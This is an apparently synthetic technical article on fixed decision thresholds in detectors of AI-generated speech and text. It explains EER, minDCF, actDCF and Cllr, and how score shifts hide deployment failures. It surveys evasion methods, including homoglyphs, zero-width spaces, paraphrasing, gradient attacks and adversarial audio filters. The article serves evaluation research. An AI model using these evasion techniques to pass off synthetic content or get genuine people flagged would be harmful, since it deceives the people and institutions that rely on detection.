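# Fixed decision thresholds in detectors of AI-generated speech and text under adversarial perturbation

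## How does a detector reach a verdict, and how is its threshold set?

A detector of AI-generated speech or text is a program that gives a recording or passage a number, the *score*, and flags the item as AI-made if the score reaches a cut-off, the *threshold*. Throughout, a higher score means the item is more likely to be AI-made. Speech detectors protect telephone systems that recognise people by voice, and they can pick out cloned voices on social media. Text detectors are used in academic integrity checks, content moderation and hiring.

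A detector's operator usually sets the threshold once, using *clean data*, meaning speech or text that nobody has altered since it was recorded, written or generated. If the threshold is then left unchanged, it is called a *fixed threshold*. But people compress recordings and correct the grammar in text, and some alter an item specifically to change the verdict. Any of these changes can move the score. When scores move and the threshold does not, the detector's error rates differ from those the operator measured.

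### What the detectors compute

Speech researchers call a genuine recording of a person *bona fide*. Speech is *spoofed* if a machine synthesised it, or converted it from another voice, to imitate someone. Much of the field's data comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for spoofing detectors. One standard detector design comes from *AASIST* (2021). *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) combined it with a large pre-trained speech network, and this combination is still widely used.

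The combined detector takes about four seconds of raw waveform. The pre-trained network, wav2vec 2.0 XLS-R, turns the waveform into a sequence of feature vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Before any training on spoofed speech, this network went through *self-supervised* training on recordings in 128 languages, in which it learned to pick the correct match for masked stretches of audio from a set of distractors. Another encoder condenses the vectors into a map over frequency and time, from which AASIST builds a graph of frequency regions and a graph of moments. Attention layers pass information between the nodes, with a learned weight on each connection, so the detector can combine evidence of an oddity in one frequency band with evidence of an oddity at one moment. Pooling steps drop the lower-ranked nodes, which, according to *SpAArSIST* (2026), concentrates the remaining computation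 on the most suspicious parts of the signal. The last layer outputs one number for bona fide and one for spoofed, and their difference can serve as the score. Tak and colleagues trained the whole detector on ASVspoof 2019 recordings, whose spoofed speech comes from only six algorithms.

Text detectors come in more varieties. Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *DetectZoo*, gathered 36 of them into one toolkit. Many start from the observation that machines favour predictable words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so it can measure how surprising a passage is. The average surprise per token is the log-perplexity:

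$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Log-perplexity is misleading on its own. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Under a language model that was not given the request, the result had a higher log-perplexity than the average human text. Their detector, Binoculars, therefore divides log-perplexity by *cross-perplexity*, which measures how unlikely one language model's predictions are, on average, according to a closely related model reading the same passage. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low. Human text averages a ratio of around 1, while the capybara passage scored 0.73, below the 0.901 threshold under which Binoculars classifies text as machine-made.

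A trained classifier instead learns from labelled examples how to score a text. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) uses as its baseline detectors the text encoders BERT and RoBERTa, trained further on labelled human and ChatGPT answers. The encoder condenses a passage into a vector $h$, and a final layer computes $\sigma(Wh+b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output looks like the probability that a machine wrote the text, but it may not be a reliable estimate of that probability, which matters when someone sets the threshold at 0.5. Customers of commercial detectors generally cannot inspect any of this, since they pay for access, submit a text and receive only a score.

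### Ten items and two kinds of error

From the score onwards, speech and text work alike. Suppose a detector has scored five genuine items and five AI-made ones (the numbers are invented):

| Score | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI | AI | AI | genuine | AI | AI | genuine | genuine | genuine | genuine |

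With the threshold at 0.75, the detector flags five items, including a genuine one that scored 0.83. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of genuine items that the detector flags, here one of the five genuine items, or 20%. The detector also misses one AI-made item, which scored 0.71. The *false-negative rate* (FNR), the share of AI-made items that pass as genuine, is also 20%, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR), which is 1 minus the FNR, is 80%. Because each rate is calculated within one class, a sudden increase in AI-made items would not change these rates, as long as the items in each class scored as before.

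Other thresholds give a different balance between catching AI-generated items and passing genuine ones. *Balanced accuracy*, in the last column, is the average of the TPR and the share of genuine items that pass.

| Threshold | FPR | FNR | TPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.70 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

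The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a random AI-made item scores higher than a random genuine one, so it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. The items in the table form 25 pairs of one AI-made and one genuine item. The AI-made item scores higher in all but two pairs, both of which include the genuine item at 0.83, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92.

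The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FPR and FNR are equal, here 20% at 0.75. It is the main metric reported for speech detectors, and it has become very small. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper, reports an EER of 0.14% on the ASVspoof 5 test data and lists four commercial detectors with EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%. The evaluator finds the EER threshold after the test, using the correct labels, so Zhou and Wang (2026) call it an "oracle" threshold in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*.

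Text researchers rely more on the AUROC and on the TPR at a stated FPR, such as 1% or 5%. Hans and colleagues prefer the TPR at a very low FPR, because wrongly accusing a human writer does the most harm and because the AUROC often does not reflect performance at such low rates. A TPR at a stated FPR can also depend on an oracle threshold, one chosen using the test set's labels. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), for instance, sets the threshold for the "TPR at 5% FPR" in its main comparison from each test set's own ROC curve, and tests a frozen threshold only in a separate experiment.

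The two fields also name the errors differently, which invites mistakes. Speech papers usually treat the bona fide speaker as the person to let in, so rejecting a genuine recording is a *miss* or *false rejection*, and accepting a spoofed one is a *false alarm* or *false acceptance*. The speech field's miss rate (FRR) is therefore the text field's FPR, and its false alarm rate (FAR) is the text field's FNR. But *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (2026) uses FPR and FNR in the text field's sense. Some detectors also give lower scores to more suspicious items. Zhou and Wang subtract the spoofed output from the bona fide output, so genuine speech scores high, and Binoculars gives machine text low scores. Multiplying such scores by −1 corrects the direction without changing how the items rank by suspicion. *DWT-Fusion* (2026) does this whenever human texts average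 higher than machine texts on the calibration data.

### Choosing the threshold on clean data

Researchers usually set a speech detector's threshold at the EER point of a labelled clean set. Zhou and Wang did this with the detector of Tak and colleagues, which has an EER of 0.21% on their ASVspoof 2019 recordings, and got a threshold of 4.97 on their score scale. Even with 3,300 bona fide recordings, the two error rates cross over a short interval, and any threshold from 4.97 to 5.44 would have worked about as well. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) pools six benchmarks and takes one EER threshold per detector from the pool. The EER point is convenient for comparing systems, but it is not necessarily a good operating threshold. For the ten items above, the EER threshold of 0.75 is clearly a bad choice, because 0.70 has the same FPR and catches every AI-made item.

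A deployer who worries about false accusations can instead choose a target FPR, $\alpha$, and derive the threshold from it. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives a rule for doing this without any AI-generated samples. The deployer scores $m$ genuine texts, sorts the scores from low to high, and flags any text that scores above the $(m-k)$-th value, where $k$ is $\alpha m$ rounded down. With 1,000 texts and a 1% target, $k$ is 10 and the threshold is the 990th score, which is the 99th percentile.

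Setting a threshold for a target false-positive rate requires many genuine items. *IdeaLens* (2026) accepts a threshold only if it rests on at least 25 expected false positives, so 10,000 genuine documents in one format support a target no stricter than 0.25%. By that standard, the 0.005% target in *SnapJudge* (2026) would require half a million genuine items. At such extreme scores, limited numerical precision also makes probabilities indistinguishable from one another, so *SnapJudge* uses the raw outputs (logits) instead.

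A threshold set at a percentile can also miss its target FPR on new data, even clean data of the same kind, so careful studies check it. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set the threshold at the 99th percentile on half of their clean human documents and measured the FPR on the other half. Pooled over nine detectors, the FPR was 1.1% on one collection and 0.9% on another. A variant of the rule also uses AI-made items to choose among the thresholds that keep the FPR within the limit. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* uses 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts and picks the threshold with the highest TPR, subject to an FPR of at most 5%. Its own detector then has an FPR of 4.95% and a TPR of 78.85%.

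Other researchers maximise balanced accuracy. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* does this and gets thresholds of 0.72 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa. *CrisisFake* (2026) maximises the Youden statistic (TPR minus FPR), which always picks the same threshold as balanced accuracy. It also sets separate thresholds with a capped FPR. Hans and colleagues set the Binoculars threshold of 0.901 by maximising plain accuracy, which equals balanced accuracy on their collections because these had equal numbers of human and machine texts. This rule is weak because it does not limit false positives. For the ten items, it picks a threshold of 0.70, which flags one genuine item in five.

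If the two errors do unequal harm, the deployer can weight them accordingly and pick the threshold with the lowest *detection cost*, a weighted sum of FPR and FNR. If a false positive counts three times as much as a false negative, a threshold of 0.70 has a detection cost of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, while 0.85 has a detection cost of 0.4 and is the better choice. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, minimise such a cost on the clean test recordings and keep that threshold for everything that follows. Because they tune on the test recordings, their clean figure is the best the detector could have achieved. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), who organised the latest challenge, also compute a threshold in *ASVspoof 5* directly from the assumed error weights and the assumed frequency of spoofing, without using any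 scores. This works only if the scores accurately reflect the strength of the evidence.

The same condition applies to the default of 0.5, which has no special meaning if the score is not a probability. *QBFF* (2026) calls this condition *calibration*: about 90% of the recordings that a calibrated detector rates as 90% likely to be bona fide are bona fide. A detector can rank items very well and still lack this property. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of text detectors, tested a cut-off of 0.5 on human-written text. A RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT answers flagged 15.8% of it, and GLTR, an older likelihood-based detector, flagged 99.3%. Binoculars flagged none, but its scores for human-written text were so low in this set-up that even an FPR of 5% required a cut-off below 0.1.

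### Why the threshold stays fixed

All of these rules except the default and the direct calculation from costs need items of known origin, even if only texts known to be human-written. The items that reach a detector in use are unlabeled. An operator might see the share of flagged items rise from 5% to 10% without knowing whether more AI-generated material is arriving or the detector is flagging genuine items more often. To find out, someone would have to establish the origin of a representative sample by other means.

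Test designs increasingly copy this constraint. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* rules out a separate threshold for each language because setting one would require labelled speech in that language. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) calibrates one threshold on its source data and contrasts this with the common practice of re-tuning on every new data set, which no moderation system or school could do. Operators may recalibrate occasionally, when they have gathered new labelled data, but the threshold stays fixed in between.

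### Perturbations and attackers

A *perturbation* is a change to an item that leaves its meaning or sound largely intact. It is *adversarial* if someone chose it to change the detector's verdict. Many perturbations are made for other reasons. Phone networks and websites compress audio, so Wang and colleagues ran both bona fide and spoofed recordings through mp3, several telephone codecs and a neural codec. Studio tools reduce the difference between loud and quiet passages, and *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) found that this makes detectors more likely to flag genuine speech. In *Temporal Anchors*, splicing genuine speech raised one detector's FPR from 2.89% to 25.63% at a fixed threshold. Writers perturb text when they correct its grammar or change its formatting. Researchers also perturb items to find out which cues a detector depends on. Rubio and colleagues, for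 example, add four seconds of silence or noise to a recording, or filter out a frequency band.

Adversarial perturbations differ mainly in what the attacker can see. A *black-box* attacker knows nothing of the detector's inner workings. Dugan and colleagues assume an attacker who has one attempt and no knowledge of the detector, and who can use eleven types of edit. Some are nearly trivial, such as British spelling, invisible zero-width spaces between characters, or look-alike letters from another alphabet (*homoglyphs*). Others swap in synonyms or have a language model paraphrase the whole text. The researchers reviewed the results by hand and limited the more conspicuous edits, for example by deleting only half of the articles ("a", "an" and "the").

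More patient attackers can practise on detectors similar to the one they want to fool. For ASVspoof 5, the contributors of spoofed speech queried *surrogates*, which stood in for the detectors that the challenge would later test, and used the outputs to tune their voice-cloning systems. Four of the sixteen attacks in the test data also include Malafide, an adversarial filter made to defeat spoofing detectors.

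With the detector's weights in hand, an attacker can do better than trial and error. A *gradient-based* attack computes how the score $s$ responds to a tiny change in each part of the input $x$ and then moves every part slightly in the helpful direction. In its simplest form, for an attacker who wants a lower score,

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x)),$$

where a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the change hard to hear. This suits audio, whose samples can take almost any value. Text offers no word that is 1% different from another, so there the gradient can only suggest which words to replace. An attacker without the weights can run the same computation on a surrogate and hope that the result carries over. Hans and colleagues offer no guarantee for Binoculars against a motivated adversary of any sort.

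Attackers also differ in which error they want to cause. Most research concerns attackers who want to hide AI-made items by pushing their scores below the threshold, which raises the FNR. An attacker may instead want to get genuine items flagged by pushing their scores up, which raises the FPR. A politician might do this to pass off an embarrassing recording as fake, or a student might do it to get another student accused of cheating. In the ten-item example, with the threshold at 0.75, the AI-made item at 0.78 escapes detection if its score falls by a little over 0.03, and the genuine item at 0.56 is flagged if its score rises by 0.19.

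The same edit can shift the scores of both genuine and AI-made items, possibly by different amounts. Shill and Nandi therefore argue for *two-sided evaluation*, which perturbs both. Most earlier robustness tests perturbed only AI-made items. Genuine scores stay the same in such tests, so the FPR at a fixed threshold cannot change, even if the edit would affect the scores of genuine items.

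## How can error rates change while a cost-sensitive score stays the same?

The weighted sum of FPR and FNR that some deployers minimise to choose a threshold is also a common test metric, the *detection cost function* (DCF). Speech researchers usually report the lowest DCF that any threshold could have reached on the test data. This means refitting the threshold to the test scores, even if a perturbation has shifted them. The reported minimum can therefore stay the same while a deployed detector with a fixed threshold starts to miss a third of AI-made recordings.

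### The ASVspoof 5 cost

For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues assumed a service that receives mostly genuine speech. In their scenario 5% of recordings are spoofed, rejecting a genuine recording costs 1 unit, and accepting a spoofed one costs 10. The expected cost per recording is then

$$0.95 \times 1 \times \mathrm{FPR} + 0.05 \times 10 \times \mathrm{FNR} = 0.95\,\mathrm{FPR} + 0.5\,\mathrm{FNR}.$$

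Dividing by 0.5, the expected cost of passing every recording, gives the form that the challenge uses:

$$\mathrm{DCF} = b \cdot \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}, \qquad b = \frac{C_{\mathrm{FP}}}{C_{\mathrm{FN}}} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} = \frac{1}{10} \cdot \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 1.9.$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the cost of rejecting a genuine recording, $C_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the cost of accepting a spoof, and $\pi$ is the assumed share of spoofed recordings. $C_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is ten times $C_{\mathrm{FP}}$, but genuine recordings are assumed to be 19 times as common as spoofs, so one percentage point of FPR adds nearly twice as much to the score as one point of FNR.

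A detector that passes everything has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1, so its DCF is 1. One that flags everything has a DCF of 1.9, and one that is wrong about every item has a DCF of 2.9. On these assumptions, any detector with a DCF above 1 is worse than no detector. For the ten items scored earlier, a threshold of 0.70 gives a DCF of 1.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, slightly better than the 0.40 at a threshold of 0.85.

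The formula also applies to text. A university would set $b$ to 10 if it considered a false accusation ten times as bad as missing an AI-written essay and expected half of its essays to be AI-written.

### Minimum cost, actual cost and Cllr

The *minDCF* is the lowest DCF any threshold could reach on the test data. Like the EER, it requires the correct labels. The *actDCF* is the DCF at a threshold fixed in advance.

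ASVspoof 5 uses the threshold that follows from the assumed costs and spoofing rate. To derive it, suppose a detector's score is a *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how many times likelier the recording is if a machine made it than if a person did. Flagging is the cheaper decision when

$$C_{\mathrm{FN}}\,\pi\,p(x \mid \mathrm{AI}) > C_{\mathrm{FP}}\,(1-\pi)\,p(x \mid \mathrm{genuine}),$$

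which means that the score exceeds $\log b$, or 0.64. At that score, with 5% of recordings spoofed, the probability that this one is spoofed is only 1 in 11. Flagging at such a low probability makes sense because accepting a spoof is so expensive.

Many detectors in the 2024 challenge did not produce log-likelihood ratios, and their actDCF was very poor. The table compares three entries with a detector from November 2026. "Open" entrants could use outside training data and "closed" entrants could not.

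| Detector | EER | minDCF | actDCF | Cllr (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45, open | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T27, open | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |
| T24, closed | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.42 |
| *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* | 0.14% | 0.0036 | 0.0064 | 0.015 |

T45 won the open condition, which the organisers ranked by minDCF. Its outputs ran from 0 to 1, with higher values for genuine speech. After a change of sign they run from −1 to 0, so all fall below the 0.64 threshold and T45 passes every recording. Fourteen of the 34 open entries had an actDCF of exactly 1.

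In 2026, Wang and colleagues recomputed the cost from T45's scores while varying the assumed frequency of spoofing from 0.1% to 99.9%, which moves the threshold. Over much of that range, T45 did no better than a detector that gives every recording the same label. They then converted each output $y$ to $\log(y/(1-y))$, which alone brought the cost close to the lowest that any recalibration could achieve.

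The organisers' main argument for ranking by minDCF is that this repair is easy. A high actDCF can come from poor separation of the classes or from a badly placed threshold, and it is impossible to tell which from the actDCF alone. Building a better detector may take months, while rescaling takes minutes, so a ranking by actDCF could place a good design low because of a scaling mistake. Ranking by minDCF is reasonable for a contest. But the organisers had abandoned the EER partly because real thresholds must be set in advance, and minDCF also ignores that requirement. They now suggest that future editions may use a calibration-sensitive metric as the main one.

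One such metric is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost* (Cllr), which uses no threshold but does depend on the numerical values of the scores. With higher scores meaning more likely AI-made, it is

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\log_2\!\left(1+e^{s_i}\right) + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A}\log_2\!\left(1+e^{-s_j}\right)\right],$$

where $G$ is the set of genuine items and $A$ the set of AI-made ones. A detector that gives every item a score of 0 has a Cllr of exactly 1 bit. Confident mistakes are expensive. If a detector rates an AI-made item as 100 times likelier to be genuine, the item contributes 6.7 bits to its class average, and if the detector is equally confident in the right direction, the item contributes 0.014.

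Two costs related to the DCF cover systems that also check who is speaking. *t-DCF* (2018) defines a cost that counts the errors of both a spoofing detector and the speaker verification system it works in tandem with. *a-DCF* (2024) defines a cost for any system with a single final score. It adds up the weighted rates of rejecting the right speaker, accepting a different person and accepting a spoof, all at one threshold. ASVspoof 5 reports the minimum of each cost over possible thresholds, so both have the same weakness as minDCF.

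### Why an order-preserving change leaves minDCF alone

Suppose a perturbation changes every score from $s$ to $g(s)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing. The items stay in the same order, although all their scores may change.

Take any threshold $t$ on the old scores. An item has $s > t$ exactly when $g(s) > g(t)$. The threshold $g(t)$ therefore flags the same items on the new scores as $t$ flagged on the old ones, and it has the same FPR and FNR. Conversely, any threshold on the new scores flags the top $k$ items for some $k$. Since the order is unchanged, an old threshold just below the $k$-th highest score would have flagged those same items. Tied items stay tied, so they cause no difficulty. The set of achievable error pairs,

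$$P = \{(\mathrm{FPR}(t), \mathrm{FNR}(t)) : t \in \mathbb{R}\},$$

is thus identical before and after. The ROC curve is a plot of $P$, with the TPR in place of the FNR. The EER is the point in $P$ where the rates are equal. And minDCF is the minimum of $b \cdot \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}$ over $P$, so it cannot change either, whatever the value of $b$. Zhou and Wang prove this for the ROC curve and the EER, and note that the same result applies to any threshold-based cost.

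Squaring the scores of the ten items keeps their order but lowers the genuine item at 0.83 to 0.69 and the AI-made items at 0.78 and 0.71 to 0.61 and 0.50. At the old threshold of 0.70, the FPR falls from 20% to 0 and the FNR rises from 0 to 40%. The minDCF remains 0.38 because a threshold of 0.49, the square of 0.70, would flag exactly the items that 0.70 flagged before.

minDCF stays the same if a perturbation changes the distributions of genuine and AI-made scores by the same strictly increasing function. Individual items can still change order. For example, if two genuine items swap scores, FPR and FNR stay the same at every threshold. If the perturbation instead maps different scores to the same value, such as by capping all scores above some limit, it removes some of the available thresholds, so minDCF can rise but cannot fall.

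Deployers can also benefit from a change that leaves minDCF the same. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, rescales a detector's scores by logistic regression fitted to the ASVspoof 5 development data. On the test data, this cut one detector's actDCF from 0.417 to 0.224 and its Cllr from 1.28 to 0.56 bits. Such a rescaling preserves the order of the scores if its slope is positive, so an evaluator looking only at minDCF would have seen no improvement.

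### A worked example

Let genuine scores follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and let AI-made scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The log-likelihood ratio at score $s$ works out to $4s$. The cheapest threshold is where $4s = \log 1.9$, which gives $s = 0.16$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \Phi(0.16 + 2) = 1.5\%, \qquad \mathrm{FNR} = \Phi(0.16 - 2) = 3.3\%,$$

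and the cost is 1.9 × 0.015 + 0.033 = 0.062. The deployer fixes the threshold there.

Now suppose a processing step lowers every score by 1.5. The AI-made scores then have a mean of 0.5, barely above the threshold, and 37% of them fall below it. The deployer's cost rises to 0.37. An evaluator who recomputes minDCF lowers the threshold by the same amount, to −1.34, and gets 0.062 again.

If the perturbation lowers only the scores of AI-made samples, the FNR at the old threshold is again 37%, but the two distributions now overlap more. Changing the threshold cannot reduce this overlap, so minDCF rises to 0.29.

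| | EER | minDCF | FPR at 0.16 | FNR at 0.16 | actDCF | Cllr (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3% | 0.062 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 0.062 | 0.09 |
| All scores lowered by 1.5 | 2.3% | 0.062 | 0.01% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Only AI-made scores lowered by 1.5 | 10.6% | 0.29 | 1.5% | 37% | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The Cllr column uses $4s$ as the log-likelihood ratio throughout, as would a deployer who had calibrated the detector on clean data. Cllr rises sharply in both cases.

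The example also suggests how to divide up the damage. Write $\tau$ for the old threshold and mark costs after the perturbation with a prime. If $\tau$ was the best threshold on clean data, then

$$\mathrm{DCF}'(\tau) - \mathrm{minDCF} = \underbrace{\left[\mathrm{minDCF}' - \mathrm{minDCF}\right]}_{\text{lost ranking}} + \underbrace{\left[\mathrm{DCF}'(\tau) - \mathrm{minDCF}'\right]}_{\text{misplaced threshold}}.$$

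When all scores fall together, the misplaced threshold causes the whole increase of 0.31. When only the scores of AI-made recordings fall, the increase is 0.33, with 0.22 due to worse ranking and 0.11 to the misplaced threshold. A deployer with labelled examples of the perturbed recordings could remove the 0.11 by moving the threshold to −0.49, but removing the 0.22 would require a better detector.

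Rubio and colleagues report the relative increase in DCF at their clean-data threshold, $(\mathrm{DCF}'(\tau) - \mathrm{DCF}(\tau))/\mathrm{DCF}(\tau)$. This measures the harm to a deployer who keeps that threshold, which minDCF does not. In the example, the increase is 4.9 for the common shift and 5.4 for the one-sided shift, so it barely distinguishes two very different problems. An evaluator needs both the fixed-threshold DCF and minDCF to tell them apart.

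A perturbation can even improve minDCF while the deployed detector gets worse. If the genuine scores fell by 2 and the AI-made scores by 1.5, the classes would be further apart, so the AUROC would rise and minDCF would drop to 0.033. But the detector would miss 37% of the AI-made items at its fixed threshold.

Real perturbations don't shift every score equally. The same codec may lower one recording's score by 1 and another's by 2. Suppose the drop averages 1.5 in both classes but varies between items, independently of their original scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then minDCF rises to 0.10 and the cost at the old threshold rises to 0.38. The increase the evaluator sees in minDCF is about an eighth of the increase in the deployer's cost. Perturbations that raise minDCF slightly while raising the cost at the old threshold by much more are probably much more common than ones that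 leave minDCF exactly unchanged.

### When an attacker alters only the fakes

The common shift describes a phone network or website that processes every recording in the same way. Attackers usually control only their own recordings. If they lower the scores of those recordings while genuine scores stay the same, the ranking gets worse and minDCF usually rises too.

In the ASVspoof 5 results, the cost-sensitive score, minDCF, generally did change under adversarial filtering. The challenge applied Malafide, a filter aimed at spoofing detectors, to several sets of spoofed recordings but never to genuine ones. Among the better half of the closed entries, Malafide raised minDCF substantially for one modern speech synthesiser. Malacopula, a filter aimed at speaker verification, did less harm. The winning closed entry had a lower minDCF on two of the attacks that used Malacopula than on the versions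 without these filters, so an adversarial change to the fakes does not always help the attacker.

Ali, Subramani and Malik (2024), in *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, report the effect for a single detector. They trained AASIST on the challenge data plus copies with added noise, reverberation, compression, resampling and low-pass filtering. On the same synthesiser, the detector gave these results:

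| Attack | EER | minDCF | actDCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesiser alone | 14.9% | 0.428 | 0.963 |
| With Malafide | 30.2% | 0.865 | 0.998 |
| With Malafide and Malacopula | 41.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Here minDCF more than doubles, while actDCF hardly moves because it was already close to 1. The detector was so badly calibrated for the challenge's threshold that an attack could add very little to actDCF. An unchanged actDCF therefore doesn't prove robustness either, and comparing the values before and after an attack isn't very informative unless the clean value is good.

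Newer detectors may resist these particular filters. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports detection rates of at least 99.9% on 15 of the 16 attacks, including those that use either filter. However, both filters are at least two years older than the detector.

One-sided attacks usually move minDCF, but they can leave it almost unchanged when the detector is very accurate. Suppose genuine scores have a mean of −5 and AI-made scores a mean of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Hardly any item scores near 0, so the clean cost is almost the same over a wide range of thresholds. A threshold of 2 misses only 0.13% of the AI-made items, so a deployer has no reason to avoid it. If an attacker then lowers the AI-made scores by 3, into the gap between the classes, half of them fall below the threshold and the deployer's cost jumps from 0.001 to 0.50. But the altered items still score far above nearly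 all genuine ones, so minDCF stays below 0.001.

Clean data offer little guidance on where in such a gap to set the threshold. A very low minDCF before and after an attack may therefore be less informative about a deployed detector than a moderate minDCF would be, because there is more room to misplace the threshold.

### Errors that offset each other

Even the cost at the fixed threshold can miss a change, because it adds two error rates together. If the FPR falls from 4% to 2% while the FNR rises from 3% to 6.8%, the DCF is

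$$1.9 \times 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.106 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.9 \times 0.02 + 0.068 = 0.106.$$

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 5,000 of them spoofed. Its detector used to reject 3,800 genuine callers and accept 150 spoofed calls, and now it rejects 1,900 and accepts 340. Both outcomes score 5,300 under the challenge's weights, but the bank's fraud department would probably consider the second worse because more than twice as many impostors get through.

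Whether the errors offset each other depends on the weights. With the university's $b$ of 10, the same change would lower the cost from 0.43 to 0.27. If half of all recordings were spoofed and the error costs were those of ASVspoof 5, $b$ would be 0.1 and the cost would roughly double, from 0.034 to 0.070.

An order-preserving shift in scores can change the error rates while leaving both actDCF and minDCF the same. In the normal example with means of −2 and 2, the DCF falls and then rises as the threshold increases, so two thresholds on opposite sides of the minimum can have equal costs. If the deployer sets the threshold slightly too low, at −0.2, the FPR is 3.6%, the FNR is 1.4% and the cost is 0.082. If all scores then fall by about 0.735, the threshold is too high relative to the scores. The FPR drops to 0.6% and the FNR rises to 7.1%, but the cost is still 0.082. The minDCF also stays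 at 0.062 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Five times as many AI-made items now escape detection, and an evaluator who reported only minDCF and actDCF would miss the change. The only sure way to reveal it is to report the FPR and FNR separately.

### A minimum cost that can rise no further

The minDCF cannot exceed 1, because a threshold above every score passes everything and gives a DCF of 1. Once a detector reaches this ceiling, it can keep getting worse without any change in its minDCF.

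The AASIST detector that Ali and colleagues trained has a minDCF of 1.0 on two attacks with different error rates. The first combines a modern synthesiser with two adversarial filters. Its EER is 41.2%, so the detector's scores still provide some useful information for separating these fakes from real speech. The second uses MaryTTS, an old system that joins recorded fragments of speech, with no adversarial filter. Its EER is 56.7%, which means that the detector tends to rank these fakes as more genuine than real speech.

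minDCF can reach its ceiling well before the scores become useless. At the EER threshold, both error rates equal the EER, so the DCF is 2.9 times the EER. Once the EER exceeds about 34%, that threshold has a higher DCF than passing everything. Another threshold may still do better than passing everything, but for weak detectors often none does. If none does, an attack could raise the FNR at a fixed threshold from 60% to 90% without changing minDCF.

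### How much of this has anyone measured?

No published study appears to show an adversarial attack that changes the error rates at a fixed threshold but leaves the minDCF the same, and none seems to test this effect in both speech and text. The argument for it relies on the derivation above and on analogous results for the EER and the AUROC, which also stay the same when scores change but keep their order.

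The closest measured example comes from *QBFF* and involves new recordings, with no attack. *QBFF* trained detectors on ASVspoof 5 and tested them on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and faked speech by celebrities and politicians taken from social networks and video platforms. The detectors in the table below share the same pre-trained speech network and type of classifier, but they use different methods to condense the network's output into a single vector. These methods are MHFA and AASIST, which both use attention, and simple averaging. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

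| Condensing method | minDCF, ASVspoof 5 → In-the-Wild | actDCF, ASVspoof 5 → In-the-Wild | Rise from lost ranking | Rise from misplaced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHFA | 0.233 → 0.229 | 0.278 → 0.659 | −0.004 | 0.385 |
| AASIST | 0.285 → 0.370 | 0.424 → 0.768 | 0.085 | 0.259 |
| Averaging | 0.186 → 0.377 | 0.263 → 0.690 | 0.191 | 0.236 |

The last two columns use the split from the worked example. These thresholds were already not quite optimal on ASVspoof 5, so the last column shows only how much the gap between actDCF and minDCF grew.

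For the MHFA detector, minDCF is almost the same on both collections, and the EER rises only from 8.05% to 8.26%. But actDCF more than doubles, and Cllr rises from 0.56 to 2.10 bits, far worse than for a detector that gives every recording a score of 0. An actDCF of 0.659 could mean that the detector flags up to 35% of genuine speech or misses up to 66% of the fakes. Anyone who looked only at minDCF would see almost no decline on the new material.

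The other two detectors lost ranking ability as well, so deployers should not expect the MHFA result in general. That result also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.154 for the higher actDCF. The two collections differ in their speakers, recording conditions and voice-cloning systems, so minDCF may have stayed stable by coincidence, with harder fakes offsetting easier genuine speech. A cleaner test would perturb the same recordings and report minDCF and both error rates before and after.

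Zhou and Wang applied three order-preserving adjustments to one detector's scores on In-the-Wild. The EER was 11.18% each time, but the FPR at the threshold in use ranged from 47.3% to 93.2%. With the ASVspoof 5 weights, the error rates they report correspond to an actDCF between 0.91 and 1.77. The minDCF must be the same in all three cases and cannot exceed 0.32, the DCF at the EER threshold.

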